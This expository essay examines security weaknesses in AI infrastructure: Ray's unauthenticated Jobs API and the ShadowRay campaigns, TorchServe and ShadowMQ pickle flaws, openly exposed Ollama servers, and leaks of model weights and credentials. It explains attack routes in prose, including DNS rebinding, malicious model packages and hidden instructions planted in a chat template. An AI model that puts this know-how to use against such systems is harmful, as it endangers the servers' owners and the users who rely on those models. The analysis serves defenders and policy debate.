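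Some of the developers' own statements weaken this case. On the older security page, they acknowledged that "running Ray on a secured network is not always feasible". For users in that position, they offered an optional password on Redis, the database that Ray then used to coordinate its machines, so at that time they thought an imperfect password was better than none. Anyscale also had authentication on its hosted version of Ray. A hosted service needs a login more than a private cluster does, since customers connect from outside, but the company clearly didn't think a login made its customers careless.

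A cluster can have both a login and a firewall. Anyscale accepted this in the same post, writing that "reasonable minds can differ". It promised to add authentication in a future release but gave no date or version number. Until that release, Ray went against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, because a cluster worked the same even if its owner forgot to set up a firewall.

### Why users missed the warning

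Oligo Security, which had found hijacked clusters, published the main reply to Anyscale on 26 March 2024. *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* argues that many users did not know what Ray's developers assumed about the network. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the Jobs API or the CVE. A researcher who can write Python and wants to use more processors may never read any security documentation.

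Companies usually use scanners that compare their installed software with lists of known vulnerabilities. According to Oligo Security, many scanners skipped disputed entries, and the OSV database did not list the Ray vulnerability. Oligo called it a "shadow vulnerability", meaning one that scanners don't report but attackers can exploit.

Oligo also blamed the setup instructions. Many published templates for starting Ray in the cloud made the dashboard accept connections from any address. Oligo wrote that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across a cluster, also encouraged people to expose the dashboard. If so, users who followed that guide could break the rule stated elsewhere in the official documentation.

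The official record supports Oligo's argument, although Oligo sells a product that watches software while it runs and so benefits when people distrust ordinary scanners. MITRE's entry lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, but later versions had no login either, so a scanner that matched version numbers could miss them even if it didn't ignore disputed entries. The entry also misclassifies the problem as a flaw in which an attacker tricks a server into making requests. This may be left over from Bishop Fox's original post, which swapped two CVE numbers. Part of the entry dated 29 March 2024, three days after Oligo reported real attacks, lists only a proof of concept.

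OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists the flaw, still marked as disputed. The listing helps less than one for an ordinary bug because for years owners had no fixed version to install. A scanner could only prompt them to check their network settings, though this would have protected many of them.

### The first ShadowRay campaign

Oligo named the first attacks ShadowRay. Most of the clusters it identified already contained cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave an outsider control of the machine. Oligo called the attacks the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through vulnerabilities in modern AI infrastructure. The Kubeflow attacks came almost four years earlier, so the claim holds only if Ray's missing login counts as a vulnerability and Kubeflow's open dashboards count as mistakes by their owners.

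Oligo Security found passwords for companies' live databases, private keys for connecting to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack. Many of the clusters ran with full administrator rights and had access to their owners' cloud accounts. Some of the Hugging Face tokens let the holder replace existing models, so an intruder who hijacked a cluster could have planted malicious files on the hub under a trusted name.

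Oligo had evidence of actual theft for only part of this list. In Ray's history of submitted jobs, it could see that attackers had copied files of scrambled passwords. For most of the other secrets, Oligo established only that intruders could have taken them. It also warned that attackers could steal a company's models or tamper with them during training, but it did not describe a case of either.

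The campaign's start date is also uncertain. Oligo Security reported that the attacks had been going on for seven months, since 5 September 2023, but the earliest miner it saw dated from 21 February 2024. It based the September date on public scanning data showing that an internet address connected with the miner had been accepting connections on the relevant port since then. The open port meant that someone could have connected, but it doesn't show that an attack had begun. Oligo wrote only that the breach "might have started" before the flaw became public.

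Oligo valued the machines and computing power that attackers might have compromised at almost a billion dollars. It noted that renting one of Amazon's most expensive machines with graphics processors could cost $858,480 a year. At that price, a billion dollars would pay for about 1,165 machines for a year, so the estimate seems to describe the value of the hardware rather than the attackers' earnings or the victims' losses. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a pool that shared its earnings, which suggests that the operation was profitable but made far less than a billion dollars.

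### How many clusters were open in 2024

TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack* quotes a statement from Oligo that its researchers had observed "around 500 IPs that were exposed", which they thought could mean hundreds of organisations. That sounds much smaller than the thousands of compromised servers in Oligo's headline, but an IP, or internet address, often represents a whole cluster. On 28 March 2024, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 315 affected hosts worldwide (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024).

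These figures are compatible if "servers" means individual machines. Oligo's post also mentions hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. If 300 clusters had ten machines each, attackers would control 3,000 machines through 300 public addresses. There were therefore probably hundreds of victims rather than thousands, but Oligo did not publish a list that would let anyone check.

Anyscale told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, none of its customers had reported malicious activity related to the flaw. This is weak evidence that attacks were rare, because those customers used a hosted service that already had a login. The people at risk were running the free version themselves and had no particular reason to report a break-in to Anyscale.

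### The second campaign and the figure of 230,000

In November 2025, Oligo found a new group exploiting the same lack of authentication. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, traced the attacks to someone using the name IronErn440 and found signs that the attacks might have begun in September 2024. They wrote that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", submitting jobs through open dashboards and then using Ray's scheduling to start their software on every machine in a cluster. Hijacked clusters went on to attack other open ones, so the operation could spread with little human effort.

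The attackers mostly wanted computing power for mining, especially clusters with Nvidia's A100 graphics processors, which cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. They tried to use only about 60% of a cluster's capacity so that its owner would be slower to notice. Several gangs had found the same clusters and shut down one another's miners, and sometimes the owners' work. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from comments in the attack scripts that a language model had probably written the scripts.

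The attackers now used the job history, which had helped Oligo investigate the first campaign, to read the error messages from their failed commands. They then corrected the commands and tried again. Researchers need those messages to debug experiments, but without a login the dashboard also shows them to intruders.

GitLab, a site for sharing code, removed the attackers' account on 5 November after a report from Oligo. By 10 November, the attackers had moved to its rival GitHub, where they lost a repository on 17 November and opened another the same day. Blocking the accounts slowed them a little but left the clusters open.

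Using Shodan, Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that could be reached from the internet. They confirmed only that "a portion" were vulnerable or already hijacked, and others were honeypots. Some later accounts wrongly describe all the servers as compromised.

How fast the number grew is also unclear. The article compares the 230,000 with a few thousand in early 2024, but a caption in the same article describes a tenfold increase, which would put the starting figure above 20,000. Neither starting figure is close to the 500 addresses Oligo mentioned in 2024 or the 315 Censys found. Ray was becoming more popular, so a large increase is believable, but the searches probably counted different things.

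In June 2026, the programme of a conference run by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, included a talk on ShadowRay 2.0. The abstract described the campaign as still active and growing, but it gave the same figure of 230,000 as the report from seven months earlier, so it is not independent evidence that more servers had become exposed.

### An attack through the owner's web browser

Both campaigns targeted clusters that anyone on the internet could reach, which Ray's developers had told users never to allow. Another flaw, CVE-2025-62593, put people at risk even if they ran Ray only on their own laptops. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page or advertisement could use the visitor's browser to send commands to Ray on the same machine. The attack relied on DNS rebinding, which Jupyter's developers had guarded against in 2018.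 Ray tried to block requests from browsers, but the check was unreliable in Firefox and Safari. Chrome users were not exposed in this way.

This was a bug, since the check was supposed to stop such requests, but it did so much damage only because Ray had no login. With authentication on, the attack would have failed despite the faulty browser check, because the malicious page could not have read or guessed a token. The flaw also weakens Anyscale's claim that bugs in the dashboard give an attacker nothing new, since a stranger's web page had no other way to reach a program on somebody's laptop.

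Ray's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025. On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal civilian agencies had three days to fix it. Saglam, writing for Anyscale, called the listing accurate and urged anyone with an older version to upgrade, but didn't say how many victims there were.

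Users had a fixed version to install for this flaw, and the agencies had a deadline. Anyscale disputed that CVE-2023-48022 needed fixing, so owners of clusters exposed through it had neither a fixed version nor a deadline.

### From a port checker to a login

The day after Oligo published its first report, Anyscale released a tool that tests whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, and promised to include it in version 2.11 of Ray, due in April 2024. The tool only warned owners about a possible mistake and did not add a login to Ray, although TechTarget described it as an authentication tool. Anyscale cautioned that a clean result did not guarantee that every port was closed. The tool helped only people who already suspected a problem and knew where to look.

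Ray did not get authentication until November 2025, almost two years after Anyscale first promised it. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) announced that a cluster's machines and users would share a secret token and that Ray would reject any request without it. The announcement came three days after Oligo's report on the second campaign. Three days is too short to build such a feature, so the work must have started earlier, though the report may have affected when Anyscale announced it.

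Saglam wrote that the token would be "opt-out", meaning on by default, but when version 2.52.0 came out five days later, it was off by default. VulnCheck, a security company authorized to issue CVEs, published a new one the same day. *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* classifies the problem as an insecure default and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

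The new entry lasted less than a week. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, shows that VulnCheck had withdrawn it by 2 December at MITRE's request. One reason, a fair one, was that it conflicted with the existing CVE-2023-48022. The other was that it "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model". By that standard, a vendor can keep an insecure default out of the catalogue by documenting it as intended. The database hides rejected entries from searches unless the user asks for them, so this one became even harder to find than the disputed entry from 2023.

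Ray's developers had good reason to fear that a compulsory login would break things. Every machine in a cluster, and every laptop or program that sends it work, needs the same token to connect. According to Oligo, Anyscale said as early as 2023 that adding authentication would be complex and might break existing systems. PyTorch's developers faced the same difficulty when they restricted pickle files, and they also offered the protection as an option for about two years before making it the default.

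In August 2026, Saglam wrote that the token was still optional but Anyscale was working to make it the default. By mid-November, Ray's documentation described a two-step change. Version 2.59 turns authentication on for clusters that a Python program starts on its own machine, and creates the token automatically. This would protect developers against attacks like the browser-based one without extra work on their part.

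Authentication in Ray 2.59 gives less protection to the clusters that the ShadowRay attackers wanted. People who build a cluster from several machines often start the head node, the machine that coordinates the others, with a separate command. That command turns authentication on only if it finds an existing token. Otherwise it prints a warning and starts the cluster without a login, as older Jupyter servers did.

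Version 2.61 closes this gap by turning on authentication for every cluster. According to Ray's documentation for that version, the command for starting a head node fails if there is no token. Owners can still switch authentication off, but they have to do so on every machine, and Ray logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster can run code on it. The November documentation advised users to distribute tokens before upgrading to 2.61, so the full change was either very recent or still to come. Jupyter had made the equivalent change almost ten years earlier.

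The new default protects only people who upgrade. Saglam advised users to look for old copies of Ray in places they might overlook, such as long-running notebook environments and projects pinned to one version. Researchers often pin versions so that others can reproduce their results, and those projects will keep the old default until someone changes it.

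## Model servers that accept commands from anyone

Model servers need instructions about which models to load, and several popular ones accepted these, or other messages they should not have trusted, from anyone who could connect. Owners may not think of a model server as a way into the machine because its job, such as labelling photographs or continuing text, is narrower than that of a Ray cluster, which runs any program its users submit.

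### Questions and commands

A serving framework keeps a model loaded in memory so that it can answer requests quickly. The owner also has to add and remove models and give busy ones more computing power. TorchServe, which Amazon and Meta maintained for running PyTorch models, handled these jobs at separate addresses. Katz, Lumelsky and Kaplan (2024), in *Shelltorch Explained*, describe an inference address that returns predictions, a management address that controls the models, and a metrics address that reports on the system.

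A company may want the public to reach the inference address, but it has little reason to open the management address to strangers. Opening the management address was especially risky in TorchServe because a model package includes Python code, which the server runs. Anyone who could add a model could therefore run their own code on the machine.

Access to a server depends first on which network addresses it listens on. Every computer has an address called localhost, usually written 127.0.0.1, that only programs on the same computer can use. Jupyter listens only there by default. The setting 0.0.0.0 makes it listen on all the computer's addresses. Anyone on the same network can then connect, and so can anyone on the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall blocks the connection.

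### TorchServe's open management interface

In 2023, researchers at Oligo Security set up TorchServe by following its official guide. According to the documentation, the management address accepted connections only from localhost by default, but their server listened on every address and required no login. A startup script for the Docker version also printed the localhost address regardless of the real setting. An owner who checked both the documentation and the startup messages would still have been wrong about who could control the server.

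The installation guide's default configuration and the ready-made Docker image both used the open setting. This may be because a program inside a container usually has to listen on all the container's addresses to be reachable from outside. Oligo Security found the same setting in container images from Amazon and Google and in other projects built on TorchServe.

By default, TorchServe could also fetch models from any web address, so a stranger could tell an open server to download a model containing the stranger's own code. Owners could limit downloads to a list of approved sites, but the documentation put that option under performance tuning. Oligo also found an ordinary bug in how TorchServe read settings files, and named the combined flaws ShellTorch.

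Many servers were exposed, though how many is uncertain. Katz and colleagues found thousands of open servers through Censys and tens of thousands of exposed internet addresses with their own scanner, but they didn't explain the difference. Some of the addresses belonged to very large companies and national governments.

Oligo demonstrated the attack on TorchServe running in containers. It also said it was "able to compromise TorchServe servers around the world", but it identified no server it had broken into. The Register reported in October 2023 that none of the three companies involved had seen signs of anyone exploiting ShellTorch. A working attack soon appeared in Metasploit, a public toolkit for testing security, which made abuse easier but is not evidence that any occurred.

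### What Amazon and Meta changed

Oligo sent the maintainers its full report on 7 August 2023, and they fixed the settings-file bug in the development version the next day. Version 0.8.2, released on 28 August, added a warning about the default configuration, which left the management address open. Meta changed that default on 2 October, eight weeks after the report, according to Katz and colleagues.

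Meta was more reassuring. In SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies*, a spokesperson called TorchServe "an optional tool for PyTorch" and said the August patches made the attack "moot". AWS's *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023) also states that version 0.8.2 resolved the two flaws with CVE numbers, and that customers who used the containers through SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service, were not affected. The fix for the bug supports Meta's claim, but a warning about accepting models from any site protects only the owners who act on it.

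The maintainers treated that setting as the server owner's responsibility. The CVE description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023), makes the user "responsible for configuring" the list of approved sites. PyTorch still states in TorchServe's security policy that the server accepts models from all web addresses by default.

Later changes made this setting much less dangerous. The security consultancy Kroll (2024) wrote in July that authentication would be on by default from version 0.11.1. According to that version's security policy, the server requires a token and no longer lets anyone add or delete models after it starts unless the owner allows it. However, on the project's front page, all the example commands for launching a language model turn the token off, and a first-time user would probably copy one of them.

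TorchServe is no longer in development. Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, lists its repository as archived in August 2025. People who still use the last release have its safer defaults, but PyTorch warns that it plans no more security patches, so flaws found later may go unfixed.

### How copied code spread the ShadowMQ flaw

The biggest language models do not fit on one processor, so a serving framework divides the work among several programs, sometimes on different machines, that exchange messages. Many frameworks send these messages with the ZeroMQ library. Its Python version includes a convenience function that receives a message and unpickles it, which lets whoever wrote the message run code on the receiving machine.

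In 2024, Oligo's researchers noticed this function in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for its Llama models, on connections that required no authentication. After Meta fixed it, they looked at other frameworks and found nearly identical code. Oligo Security named the pattern ShadowMQ and published these results in November 2025:

| Project | Maker | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON | October 2024 |
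| vLLM | Open-source PyTorch project | Moved to a new engine without the flaw; left the old engine unfixed | May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA | Added a cryptographic check on messages | May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source PyTorch project | Incomplete fixes | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft | No fix | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

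The clearest evidence of copying is in SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also found that Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The developers wanted the other projects' fast designs and copied the unsafe messaging code with them.

The evidence that the flaw started at Meta is weaker. The Hacker News (2025) calls the Llama vulnerability the root cause, but Oligo only found it there first and does not show that any other project copied Meta's file. Copying explains some of the six cases. In the rest, developers may have independently chosen the same ZeroMQ function because it is convenient and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about it.

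Advocates of open research, such as Sonnenburg and colleagues, wanted researchers to borrow code. In ShadowMQ, copying saved work but also spread the error. A fix to the original doesn't reach the copies unless somebody notices that they need it too, and people who borrowed a file for its speed may not follow its later history. ShadowMQ is better evidence against research culture than TorchServe, whose faulty default came from a tool that two large companies maintained for running models in live products. But ShadowMQ also involved companies (Meta, NVIDIA and Modular), so the habit of copying code was not confined to academic groups.

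The vLLM entry in the table needs some qualification. Oligo describes the flaw as fixed, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) records that the maintainers "decided not to fix" the old engine. They had already turned that engine off by default in version 0.8.0, fixing it would have required extensive changes, and they expected few people to use the affected set-up. They advised anyone who did to keep it on a secure network.

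That decision seems reasonable. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* explains that the flaw affected only models spread over several machines, where secondary machines received messages from a primary one. An attacker would therefore normally have to take over the primary machine, or interfere with its messages, to exploit the others. By contrast, anyone who could connect to an open TorchServe server could control it directly.

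Oligo demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server in videos. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to model servers in live use. Many kinds of programs use ZeroMQ, so the number of vulnerable model servers must be smaller, but nobody has published it. Oligo describes no real-world attack using ShadowMQ. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed no known exploitation in the vLLM record as of 6 May 2025.

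### More pickle flaws in SGLang

SGLang's developers list xAI, Oracle Cloud, Stanford and many other organisations among its users. In March 2026, Orca Security reported two more places where SGLang unpickled messages from the network without requiring a login, along with a related flaw in a tool for replaying crashes. The maintainers had not responded by the time Orca published. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, later recorded that version 0.5.10 fixed all three. It recommended that maintainers avoid pickle altogether.

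By May, researchers had found another such flaw in the part of SGLang that generates images and other media. When CERT/CC published it, there was no patch and the maintainers had not replied. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a further flaw that affected only servers using an optional backup feature. Again, there was no patch and the maintainers had not replied.

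Meta and Modular changed the message format so that a message could no longer carry instructions. This is more thorough than changing one unsafe call at a time, which is not enough when a project uses pickle in many places.

### How many Ollama servers are open

Ollama is a tool for downloading language models and running them on one's own computer. By default, a new installation accepts connections only from the same machine, which is the default TorchServe was documented to have. But Ollama's local interface has no login, and the same server handles both questions and commands. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains that if an owner opens the server to the internet, anyone can use, download, copy or create models on it.

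The most recent count comes from Rapid7, which found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. Germany had the most, with 1,306, followed by China and the United States. Other counts differ so widely that they cannot all describe the same thing:

- In September 2025, Cisco's research group Talos found about 1,100 servers, and Censys' *Ollama Drama* reported roughly 10,600 after removing machines that looked like honeypots.
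- SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* gives a total of 175,000 from a joint study by SentinelOne and Censys.
- In April 2026, Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the Talos search and got more than 25,000 results.
- In May 2026, the security company Cyera put the number above 300,000, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

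The two largest figures are hard to reconcile with a broader count. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI software of all kinds in July 2026. Of these, 113,926 ran n8n, an automation tool. That was more than twice the number for the next most common product, the agent assistant OpenClaw, so every product other than n8n must have had fewer than 57,000. If Censys included Ollama in this count, the number of open servers on a given day is more plausibly several thousand to a few tens of thousands than 300,000.

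Home internet connections often change address, so a study that adds up addresses over a long period can count the same server several times. This may have inflated the 175,000, since SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* found that 56% of the hosts were on networks of the kind that serve homes and offices. That share also suggests that many owners were hobbyists or small businesses rather than research groups.

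Exposure is probably growing, but nobody knows how fast. Insecure Stack attributes part of the 22-fold increase it reports to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. Censys's total for all exposed AI software rose by 63% in nine months, while the exposure of industrial control systems rose by only 4%, according to Pogorelec's *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026).

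### What strangers do with them

Of the three examples, only open Ollama servers have good evidence of abuse. Rapid7 read the list of models on each server and found signs of outside access on 4,209 servers, or 54.8%. On 3,091 servers, someone had left entries with names like "beacon", which apparently marked machines that accepted commands. Models named after GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus were listed on 1,190 servers. Nobody can download those models, so these were probably small models under false names. These counts can overlap. Some of the markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the servers' owners had evidently not checked the list or had not recognised what they saw.

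These entries show that strangers could give the servers commands, but not that they took anything. On 55 servers, the names contained the locations of password files and other secrets, though Cornelißen cautions that this doesn't prove the attackers read them. The method resembles a flaw that Ollama's developers had fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers ran.

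Many intruders just want free computing. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes an attacker who used an open Ollama server to power a hacking tool that makes hundreds of requests to a model. The attacker didn't need to exploit a software flaw. An open server is also more useful for this than a stolen API key because it has no usage limit and produces no bill that might alert the owner. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoy servers in much the same way. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that attackers have since built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

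*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. About three quarters of the requests were only for information, such as which models were available, and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. An open server is therefore likely to receive requests within a day, mostly from programs collecting information.

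Servers without a running model are not safe either, since a stranger can load a model onto an open Ollama server. TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* describes about 80% of the servers in the Talos count as dormant and is too reassuring in saying that criminals could not abuse them.

As with Ray, the missing login made an ordinary bug worse. A flaw called Bleeding Llama let anyone who could reach an Ollama server read parts of its memory, which might contain API keys or other users' conversations. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) notes that Ollama released the fix on 25 February 2026, ten weeks before Cyera disclosed the flaw. Servers upgraded by then were protected, but open servers running older versions could still leak secrets.

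### Whether owners can be responsible for the network

The maintainers of TorchServe, vLLM and Ollama have left network security largely to the server's owner, as Anyscale did with Ray. Their approach has some merit, because only the owner knows whether the server is on a laptop, behind a company firewall or on a rented machine with a public address.

This argument depends on owners having correct information and making a real choice. In 2023, TorchServe's documentation told owners that the management address was private when it was open. Its current security policy is much clearer, warning about listening on all addresses and telling Docker users to connect the container's ports only to localhost or a specific address. SGLang's owners had less chance to protect themselves because the component with the March 2026 flaws listened on every network address "without user awareness", according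 to CERT/CC.

Ollama's developers have a stronger case, as their documentation matches the default. But their Docker example makes the server reachable from other machines. Cornelißen points out that ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not block this because Docker routes traffic around it. An owner who copies the official example and turns on ufw may have an open server without realising it. Ollama's example for putting the server behind nginx, a web server that can forward requests to it, also has no login, so the owner has to add one.

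Other companies' software can also undo the safe default. Cross (2026) reports in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* that NVIDIA's agent software NemoClaw opened Ollama to the network on Windows machines without any authentication. A malicious web page could then use DNS rebinding to take control of Ollama and add hidden instructions to a model's chat template. The owner had made no decision about the network, and a login like Jupyter's could still have stopped the attack.

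## Weights and credentials leaked through research-style sharing

Strangers who reach an open Ollama server can copy its models, but most of those models were free to download anyway. A developer loses much more when private weights leak. In the two best-known cases, Meta and Mistral had given the files to people they trusted, and someone passed them on. In other cases, researchers published a link or an access token that gave access to far more than they meant to share.

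### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied, and it considered applications case by case. CyberScoop quotes Meta describing the release as an effort at "further democratizing access" to AI research. This compromise between publishing the weights and keeping them private let approved researchers examine the models' internals and retrain them, which they couldn't have done with only online access. Meta could still turn away applicants it didn't trust.

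The compromise lasted a week, until someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March. Copies soon spread through torrents, in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others. Someone also asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

The leak happened in public, so Meta didn't need to detect it. The leaker was anonymous, but Meta had offered the files only to approved applicants, so one of them probably broke the terms of access or let somebody else copy the files. The immediate cause was therefore a breach of trust, not an insecure default. But because Meta wanted to share the model with researchers, it had given many people access to the files, and any of them could have committed that breach.

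### Why the application process could not stop copying

An application process controls who gets the first copies of a model's weights but has little influence over what recipients do with them. Weights are stored in ordinary files. At two bytes each, 65 billion weights take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A copy works as well as the original and runs without contacting Meta, so Meta could not see who was using one or switch it off. Meta could penalize a leaker under the terms of access only if it could identify them.

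The risk also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has a probability *p* of passing the files on, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 recipients, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. A programme meant to widen access raises *n*, which can offset the reduction in *p* from careful vetting. Real recipients aren't identical or independent, but a single careless or defiant person can still leak the files.

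Nobody can undo a leak of model weights. The owner of a leaked password can change it so that the stolen one stops working, but Meta can't disable leaked copies of a model by training a better one. Removing a torrent link from a website doesn't delete the files from the computers of people who have already downloaded them, and any of those people can share them again.

After the leak, the restrictions mainly affected people who obeyed them. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives the example of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned by Stanford researchers to follow instructions. The researchers held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta, although anyone willing to ignore Meta's terms could already use the leaked LLaMA. The article argues that openness does more good than harm overall, and points out that open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had so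 far been much more beneficial than harmful. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2023, but the same evidence is weaker support for releasing a much more capable model, because a developer who turns out to be wrong can't take the weights back.

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses, and it later published the weights of other models, up to Llama 4. People who could legally download a better model had little reason to seek out the leaked LLaMA, so the lasting harm to Meta looks small. Meta had already talked of democratising access before the leak, so the leak may have had little influence on its later policy. The open releases made the application process irrelevant, but they did not show that it could have worked. Developers who want to keep the choice of whether to release a model still need to avoid handing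 out its files before they decide.

### Miqu and the early-access customer

A model from Mistral, a French AI company, leaked in a similar way in January 2024. It appeared on Hugging Face under the name Miqu, and someone posted a link to it on 4chan. The Decoder reported that in users' first tests it generally matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly released model. On one test, it beat every language model except GPT-4.

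According to VentureBeat, some users at first suspected that Mistral had secretly released the model itself, because the company was known for releasing models with little announcement. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

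Mensch added that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Quantising a model makes the file smaller by storing each weight less precisely, which usually reduces its quality somewhat. A watermark helps the owner recognise a copy, and if every customer's copy has a different watermark, it can also show who leaked the model. Mensch didn't say whether Mistral had found the employee this way. Watermarks may discourage leaks, but they don't help the owner get a leaked model back.

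Mensch played down the loss, calling Miqu an old model that the company had "distributed quite openly". That is partly fair, since Mistral had started from weights that Meta gave away. But The Decoder reported that in some early tests Miqu did better than Mistral Medium, a newer model that Mistral was selling but kept private.

Some users thought Hugging Face should remove Miqu. In the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, one user objected that Mistral didn't seem to care and told the others to contact the company before taking anything down. The same user admitted that leaks were "kinda not playing by the rules" but defended this one as "open access to knowledge" and "the democratization of ai". Meta had used nearly the same words for a release that was supposed to stay under its control. This is only one user's post, but it shows how easily someone could use the ideals of open research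 to defend a leak.

The ideals of open research explain the reaction to Miqu better than they explain the leak. Mistral gave the files to customers for commercial reasons, and an employee of one customer leaked them. As with LLaMA, the public learned of the leak because the leaker published the model, and the leak could not be undone.

### Microsoft's 38-terabyte link

Microsoft researchers published a link to share their models, but it also exposed their private files. Their GitHub repository, robust-models-transfer, offered code and trained models for recognising images, and its instructions sent users to a web address in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In June 2023, the cloud security company Wiz found that this address gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, as it reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. The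 files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

The researchers had used a SAS token, a digitally signed web address that grants access to Azure storage. Whoever creates one chooses what it covers (one file, one folder-like container or the whole account), what visitors may do and when the link expires. The creator's browser signs the address with the storage account's key, and Azure keeps no record of the link. An administrator therefore can't look up which links exist, and an account that strangers can read may still look private. To cancel one link of this type, the administrator has to replace the account key, which also breaks every other link signed with it.

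The token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. An expiry date is a fail-safe measure in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because access ends unless somebody decides to continue it. The day after the token expired, someone extended it by 30 years, to 2051, probably because the download had stopped working.

The link also gave visitors full control of the storage account when they only needed to read from it. Anyone who found the link could have deleted or replaced the shared models. Wiz points out that the models were in pickle format, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in them, and users would have trusted the files because they came from Microsoft. A fingerprint on the GitHub page, like those in Caffe's model zoo, would have exposed a swapped file, since the link didn't let visitors change that page. Wiz reported no sign that anyone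 had altered a model.

Microsoft invalidated the token two days after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2023) quotes the company's statement that "no customer data was exposed" and that the link had put no other internal services at risk. This leaves open whether strangers had read the employees' files in the preceding years. Owners have to turn on logging separately for each storage account, and without logs it is difficult to know who used a link. Microsoft could replace the exposed passwords and keys, but it couldn't retrieve any messages that had been copied.

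According to Rewterz, Microsoft discovered that its own scanner had found the link in the repository but wrongly marked it as a false positive. The company fixed this and extended the scanner to check for SAS tokens that grant too much access.

The link's careless settings caused the damage in this case. Research norms gave the team a reason to publish a link, but didn't require it to grant full control or to expire 30 years later. Azure's design also contributed because it let users create such links without leaving a record, and companies in every industry use Azure. Wiz suggests that the team could have limited the exposure by keeping public files in a separate storage account. Users could have downloaded the models just as easily.

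### Hugging Face tokens in public code

A program that downloads a private model or uploads a new one needs a token to prove that it is acting for an account holder. The quickest way to provide one is to paste it into the code. This does no harm while the code stays on the researcher's machine, but a researcher who publishes the code, perhaps so that others can check a result, also publishes the token.

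In November 2023, the security company Lasso searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face API tokens. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reports that 1,681 of the tokens still worked and gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Most allowed only reading. The tokens of 655 users allowed changes, and 77 of these worked on an organisation's repositories. With some of these, Lasso could alter the repositories of Meta's Llama 2 and of BigScience Workshop and EleutherAI, the research groups that published the open models BLOOM and Pythia. To prove it, Lasso created a test repository under Meta's name.

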